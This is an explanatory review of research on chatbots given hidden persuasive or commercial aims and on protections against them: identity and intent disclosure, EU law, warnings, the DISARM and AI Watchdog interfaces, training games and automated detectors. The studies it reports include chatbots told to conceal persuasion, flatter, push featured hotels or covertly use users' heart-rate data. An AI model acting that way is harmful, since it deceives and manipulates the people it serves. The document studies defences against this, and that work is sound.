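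A third explanation concerns people's ability to track the truth, that is, to hold beliefs that would change if the facts were different. A sponsored chatbot that recommends a thriller would do so whether or not the book was any good, so its recommendation is almost no evidence of the book's quality, but the reader doesn't know this and treats it as evidence. Massimo Renzo describes manipulation more generally as exploiting people's efforts to respond to reasons so that those efforts fail.

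This explains why slanted advice can be worse than no advice, but it fits the guilt trip less well, since Janice may see both New York and her parents accurately. The different explanations probably apply to different cases. Sophie Gibert goes further, arguing that manipulation is never wrong in itself, only when it violates some other right, such as a right not to be deceived. Supporters of that view still have to identify the right violated in every clear case of wrongful manipulation.

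### When the belief is true

Suppose the sponsored thriller really is the best one for the woman's flight. The chatbot has given her a true belief and she enjoys the book, but only by luck, because the chatbot would have said the same about a dull one. If she concludes that it gives good advice, she will trust it next time, when its recommendation may be bad. Renzo's account covers such cases, since it includes leading people to do the right thing for the wrong reason.

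The cynical politician, by contrast, uses sound arguments to convince her voters that the environment needs protection, and they can check those arguments and repeat them to others. Her motives do not make the arguments any worse. But she has misled her voters about herself, which matters when they decide whether to trust her with the job.

A chatbot with a hidden instruction to encourage vaccination could present accurate evidence about the risks of the disease and the vaccine, which would leave people with good reasons to get vaccinated even if they later learned of the instruction. Or it could frighten them with a vivid story about one dying child. Either method might lead people to the true belief that vaccination is worthwhile, but those who believe it only because of the story would have little to say to someone with an equally frightening story about a side effect.

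## Which warnings, labels and tools reduce the influence

A warning about chatbots might make someone better at telling manipulation from honest advice, so that they resist a frightening story about a vaccine's side effects. But it might only make them more suspicious, so that they dismiss accurate evidence that the vaccine works.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study uncertain judgements, separates these two changes. It starts from the hit rate H, which is the share of manipulative messages that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of honest messages that they flag:

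- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on the horizontal axis of a standard bell-shaped curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.20) is −0.84. Sensitivity is zero for someone who flags honest and manipulative messages equally often. Bias is positive for someone reluctant to flag messages and negative for someone quick to flag them.

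Suppose a woman reads 100 manipulative messages and 100 honest ones. At first she flags 50 of the manipulative messages and 20 of the honest ones, so her sensitivity (d′) is 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84.

| | Manipulative messages flagged | Honest messages flagged | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 | 20 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| After a warning that makes her suspicious | 70 | 38 | 0.83 | −0.11 |
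| After training that makes her discerning | 70 | 20 | 1.37 | 0.16 |

The warning and the training both help her catch 20 more manipulative messages, so the difference between them shows only in how she treats honest messages. Most experiments so far have tested protections only against manipulative chatbots, so they cannot show whether a protection works like the warning or like the training.

### Disclosing what a chatbot is, or what it is for

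Identity disclosure is a notice that the speaker is an AI. Intent disclosure is a notice of what the speaker has been instructed to make the listener believe or do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared the two in an experiment with 1,500 British adults. Each person rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six turns and rated it again. The chatbot had instructions to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade. It worked in the same way for everyone, and only the notices around it differed:

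- People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the policy.
- People who saw an "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat, and a banner during it, moved 13.1 points.
- People whose card also quoted the chatbot's instructions moved 6.3 points.

The identity label made no meaningful difference, and the results rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but it gave them no new information. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% or 99% of people said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

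Such a label might matter more to someone who doesn't know a program is involved, like the volunteers who spent a week exchanging messages with a supposed human partner. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also note that their results do not cover AI-generated posts in a social media feed, where the source may be much less obvious.

People who read the instructions were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, and said they had mentally argued back more. They found the conversation more manipulative and the chatbot less likeable, but were not detectably angrier. They also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. These results are roughly what Friestad and Wright's model of persuasion knowledge predicts.

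It is not clear which part of the disclosure worked. The card revealed the chatbot's position, its method and its instruction to conceal its goal. Everyone had already been told that the conversation came from "a campaign promoting this policy", so even people without a notice had some reason to expect persuasion. Revealing the instruction to conceal may have caused much of the effect by making the campaign look dishonest. If so, a campaign that gave its chatbot no such instruction would lose less influence by disclosing its instructions. Without a balanced chatbot for comparison, the experiment also cannot show whether people became more discerning.

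### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure users learn they are interacting with an AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. The rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 50*, has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies may omit the notice if it is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that the chatbot is an AI, but the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* advises them to read this exception narrowly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

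The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) presents these duties as a way to reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation". They may well reduce deception about who is speaking. But a chatbot could comply with this rule while following secret instructions to sell a particular book, because the rule does not require the provider to reveal the chatbot's purpose.

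Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A notice does not make such a system legal. But the ban is much narrower than most philosophical definitions of manipulation, because the harm must be significant. It probably would not cover a chatbot that steered someone towards a dull thriller, even if the chatbot hid its aim.

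The EU's rules on political advertising come closest to intent disclosure. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, advertisers must label political advertisements as political and name the sponsor. If they use personal data to choose who sees an advertisement, they must also explain the main criteria and the reasoning behind them. The rules do not cover AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest them as a model.

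### A general warning before the conversation

Disclosing a chatbot's intent requires knowing its instructions, whereas anyone can issue a general warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a general warning with 3,208 Americans. People read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

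Across two experiments, a warning reduced the change in people's beliefs after talking to a chatbot by 48%, with plausible values from 37% to 60%. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if the person's opinion was near the middle.

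The warning reduced the average shift by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, so the reduction was closer to a quarter than a half. The calculations probably weight topics differently, and the 8.4-point average is very uncertain. The warning clearly helped, but "about half" is only a rough estimate of how much.

Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue. This made no detectable difference, although the groups may have been too small to show a modest one. The result is weak evidence that people don't need to know a chatbot's exact aim. When a chatbot is plainly arguing with them, a reminder that chatbots can have aims may be enough.

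The same warning might also make people less open to accurate arguments. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's general trust in AI, which they take as a sign that the protection was at least partly targeted. But someone could trust AI as much as before and still discount everything it tells them about politics, whether true or false. The experiments did not compare good arguments with bad ones, and most of the issues had reasonable arguments on both sides.

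A warning could also make chatbots less effective at correcting false beliefs. Boissin and colleagues found that a chatbot could lower people's confidence in a conspiracy theory by about 10 points. If a warning halved that effect too, those people would end up about 5 points more confident in the theory than without the warning. Orchinik and Rand leave this question for future research.

The result also may not extend to less obvious influence. General warnings failed to protect people who read stories containing errors or wrote with a slanted assistant. Warnings may work better when a chatbot openly disputes a political opinion, because people then know which statements to doubt.

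### Warnings during the conversation

A general warning cannot tell people which sentences to be careful about. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that does. DISARM works as follows:

1. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative and tags any earlier replies that used a manipulative tactic.
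2. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply names the kind of pressure as emotional, cognitive or social.
3. A user who clicks on the reply sees the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive it may serve.
4. A summary resembling a nutrition label shows how often the chatbot has used such tactics.

In the main experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. People without DISARM moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 3.3 points for people who had it.

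People who used DISARM also had less trust in the chatbot's good intentions, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0 in the other group, and they rated its advice as more biased. DISARM had a smaller effect on their plans to act on the advice. After the researchers revealed the manipulation to everyone, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less. Belief that such assistants have users' interests at heart fell more among people who had used DISARM.

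Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from people using DISARM and found no open resistance in about 40% of them. Users argued with the content of the advice in 28% of messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Users who went along with the chatbot more often also moved further towards its aim, but this may be because people who were harder to persuade argued more.

The large reduction in belief change is close to a best case, because DISARM did not have to detect the chatbot's tactics. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to plan its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface took its tags from that plan. They had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but two of them agreed only moderately on how to label 100 replies, and a language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance. Nobody in the experiment used DISARM with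 an honest chatbot, so we don't know whether a few mistaken tags would have turned people against good advice.

AI Watchdog tries to detect manipulation from the conversation. A cartoon dog beside the chat barks when a separate language model classifies a reply as manipulative. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot had instructions to use a tactic such as flattery or favouring a brand in 10 of its 28 replies. In one, it warmly recommended the hotel with the lower rating and higher price.

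| Group (30 people each) | Steered suggestions followed | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing a manipulative message | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Barking dog, with a warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Barking dog, with a warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

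Only the dismissible warning reliably reduced how often people followed the chatbot's steering. Four of the 30 people in that group chose the worse hotel, compared with 15 of the 30 without protection. The researchers had expected the written reply to protect people most. They suggest that writing may have distracted people from the chatbot's message, but the groups were too small to show that the two warnings differed in effect.

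None of the protections reliably increased detection. Across the experiment, 80% of people flagged no manipulative replies, and the groups later reported similar awareness of manipulation and similar trust in AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. That may be right, but people busy planning a trip might notice something odd and not bother to flag it, especially if the dog has already barked at the reply.

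The dog also made mistakes. In the group with the dismissible warning, the classifier identified about nine of the ten scripted tactics but also flagged about four of the 18 other replies, so roughly a third of the barks were at replies that the researchers had not scripted to be manipulative. The main results count only the suggestions that the chatbot had been steering people towards, so they do not show whether the barking also put people off good suggestions. Participants also did not have to pay for or stay in the hotel they chose.

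### Training people in advance

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried to protect people by having them play a language model in training. In a game lasting about 15 minutes, players predicted likely next words, imitated sample answers and then chose between two acceptable answers to earn a higher reward. The last stage resembles the training on human preferences that can make chatbots flatter their users. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

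Afterwards, each of the 274 participants talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money without giving a specific cause, and one helped people book a hotel while promoting "featured" hotels. The game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded, so if 50 people in 100 would have been persuaded without the game, about 37 would be with it. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

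People who had played the game were less persuaded by all three chatbots, including the one raising money for children. This looks more like greater suspicion than greater discernment, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge as a possible limitation. They also see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had played the game gave more to the charity ($72 on average, compared with $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43, compared with $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and people knew that no real money would change hands. The game also raised people's scores on a questionnaire about AI, but those scores did not predict who resisted.

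Inoculation, an older method named after vaccination, shows people a weakened example of a manipulative tactic so that they can recognise the tactic later. In the game *Bad News*, players act as producers of misinformation, and afterwards they rate tweets that use common misleading techniques as less reliable.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people in which inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything. They also cite five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying the technique, but better at judging which statements were true only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. This makes sense, because a frightening message about a disease may be manipulative and still be true.

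Most of this research concerns social media posts and other fixed messages. In a conversation, the manipulative replies are mixed in with useful ones, and the user has to act on them. The briefings in the AI Watchdog experiment were a form of inoculation. People who received them followed about 60% of the steered suggestions, compared with 72% without a briefing, but that difference could be due to chance.

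### Detecting hidden aims automatically

A program that could detect hidden aims in conversations would help regulators and makers of protective software. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested how well language models do this. They generated replies to 4,000 prompts, and half of the replies contained a hidden intention, such as promoting a product, claiming false expertise or favouring a political side. Other models then classified each reply as manipulative or not, without being told what kind of manipulation to look for.

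The table shows the results for three models. The values in the last four columns come from putting the models' average rates into the formulas for sensitivity and bias and the formula below for correct alarms.

| Model | Manipulative replies caught | Clean replies flagged | Sensitivity | Bias | Correct alarms if half of replies are manipulative | Correct alarms if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
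| o3 | 48% | 3% | 1.83 | 0.97 | 94% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | 1.72 | 0.02 | 81% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 66% | 1.64 | −1.23 | 60% | 1.5% |

Claude Opus 4 and o3 are similarly good at telling what is manipulative from what isn't. Claude Opus 4 seems far better at catching manipulation because it flags much more of everything.

False alarms matter most when manipulation is rare. If π is the share of replies that are manipulative, the share of alarms that are correct is:

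Hπ / [Hπ + F(1 − π)]

Suppose GPT-4.1 checks 10,000 replies, of which 100 are manipulative. It catches 80 of those and also flags 19% of the 9,900 clean replies, or 1,881. Only 80 of the 1,961 flagged replies, about 4%, are manipulative. An auditor would have to read about 25 flagged replies to find one manipulative one, and a user who saw so many false warnings would probably start to ignore them.

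GPT-4.1 did better when Srivastav and colleagues told it which kind of manipulation to look for, catching 88% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flagging 10% of the clean ones. But if 1 reply in 100 were manipulative, only about 8% of its flags would be correct. When neither model was told what to look for, the newer GPT-5.4 flagged fewer clean replies than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulative ones. Today's strongest models may do better than any of these.

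In other ways the test was easy, because each reply stood alone and the manipulation was overt. A detector would find much less in the bookshop chatbots' flat descriptions of rival books. Srivastav and colleagues argue that the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems will be hard to enforce while detection is this unreliable.

Regulators, however, could have inspectors read a chatbot's instructions. This would have exposed the bookshop's aim at once, but it would not reveal a tendency that comes from training, such as flattery. Inspectors could also compare many conversations. If a chatbot recommends one publisher's thrillers to most people who ask, whatever their tastes, that is suspicious even if each answer looks reasonable.

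### Why a label did little for shoppers

In the bookshop experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels removed only about 15% of the persuading chatbot's advantage over the search page, and this reduction could be due to chance. In the political experiment, disclosing intent removed about half of the influence. Nobody has tested both kinds of notice in both settings, so any explanation for the difference is conjecture.

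Naming a chatbot's sponsor may be less useful than revealing what the sponsor has told the chatbot to do. The political experiment gives this some support. Everyone in it knew that a campaign was behind the conversation, yet people who knew only that still moved by about 13 points. Orchinik and Rand's results fit this idea less well, because their general warning reduced persuasion without revealing any instructions.

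Another possible explanation is that political participants who decided to discount the chatbot could return to the rating they had given the policy a few minutes earlier. A shopper who discounts a chatbot's advice still has to choose a book and may know nothing else about the titles. This could also explain why AI Watchdog helped people avoid the worse hotel, since they could check the hotel's rating and price.

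The shoppers also had less reason to resist. The sponsored books were no worse on average, so a shopper who liked the sound of one could sensibly choose it despite the label. By contrast, people who learn that a campaign has secretly tried to change their politics may resent it. Some may also have reported a smaller change of opinion because they did not want to seem easily led.

Giving shoppers the chatbot's full instructions would test the first explanation. If they still chose the sponsored books, the difference would more likely come from what people know and care about in each setting.

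### Repeated warnings and dishonest disclosures

All of these protections were new to the people who tried them, and each experiment measured their effects within a single session. People who see the same notice every day may stop reading it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect that intent disclosure could become less effective as users get used to it. On the other hand, people who have seen several chatbots' instructions might learn to recognise the same tactics without a notice. No study has tested either possibility with chatbots over weeks or months.

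Even an honest disclosure can be hard to use, because people who learn that a chatbot can read their pulse still aren't told which of its arguments it has adjusted. Disclosure may still reduce the chatbot's influence. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) secretly gave a chatbot measurements of 24 people's heart rates and pupils while it argued with them. Before the participants knew this, they found the chatbot 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements than when it didn't. After they were told, the difference was only 0.3 points, but they may just have been tired by then, because the announcement always came halfway through.

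Disclosure can also backfire. Smith and colleagues cite research on human advisers in which people who knew about a conflict of interest sometimes gave biased advice too much weight or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

A dishonest company creates a harder problem because it writes its own disclosure. It could describe an instruction to push its own products as "helping you find what you need", or leave it out. If users came to expect honest disclosures, a false one might make them trust the chatbot more than having no disclosure would. The experiments have tested only accurate disclosures, so the size of this danger is unknown. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend making disclosures legally binding and open to audit.

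An independent monitor such as AI Watchdog would not have to rely on the company's claims, but users would have to trust the monitor. It has to read every message, and in a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. A dishonest operator could use the monitor to learn which users are easiest to influence, or have it warn only about a competitor's products. The researchers therefore want such monitors to run on the user's device and undergo independent audits.
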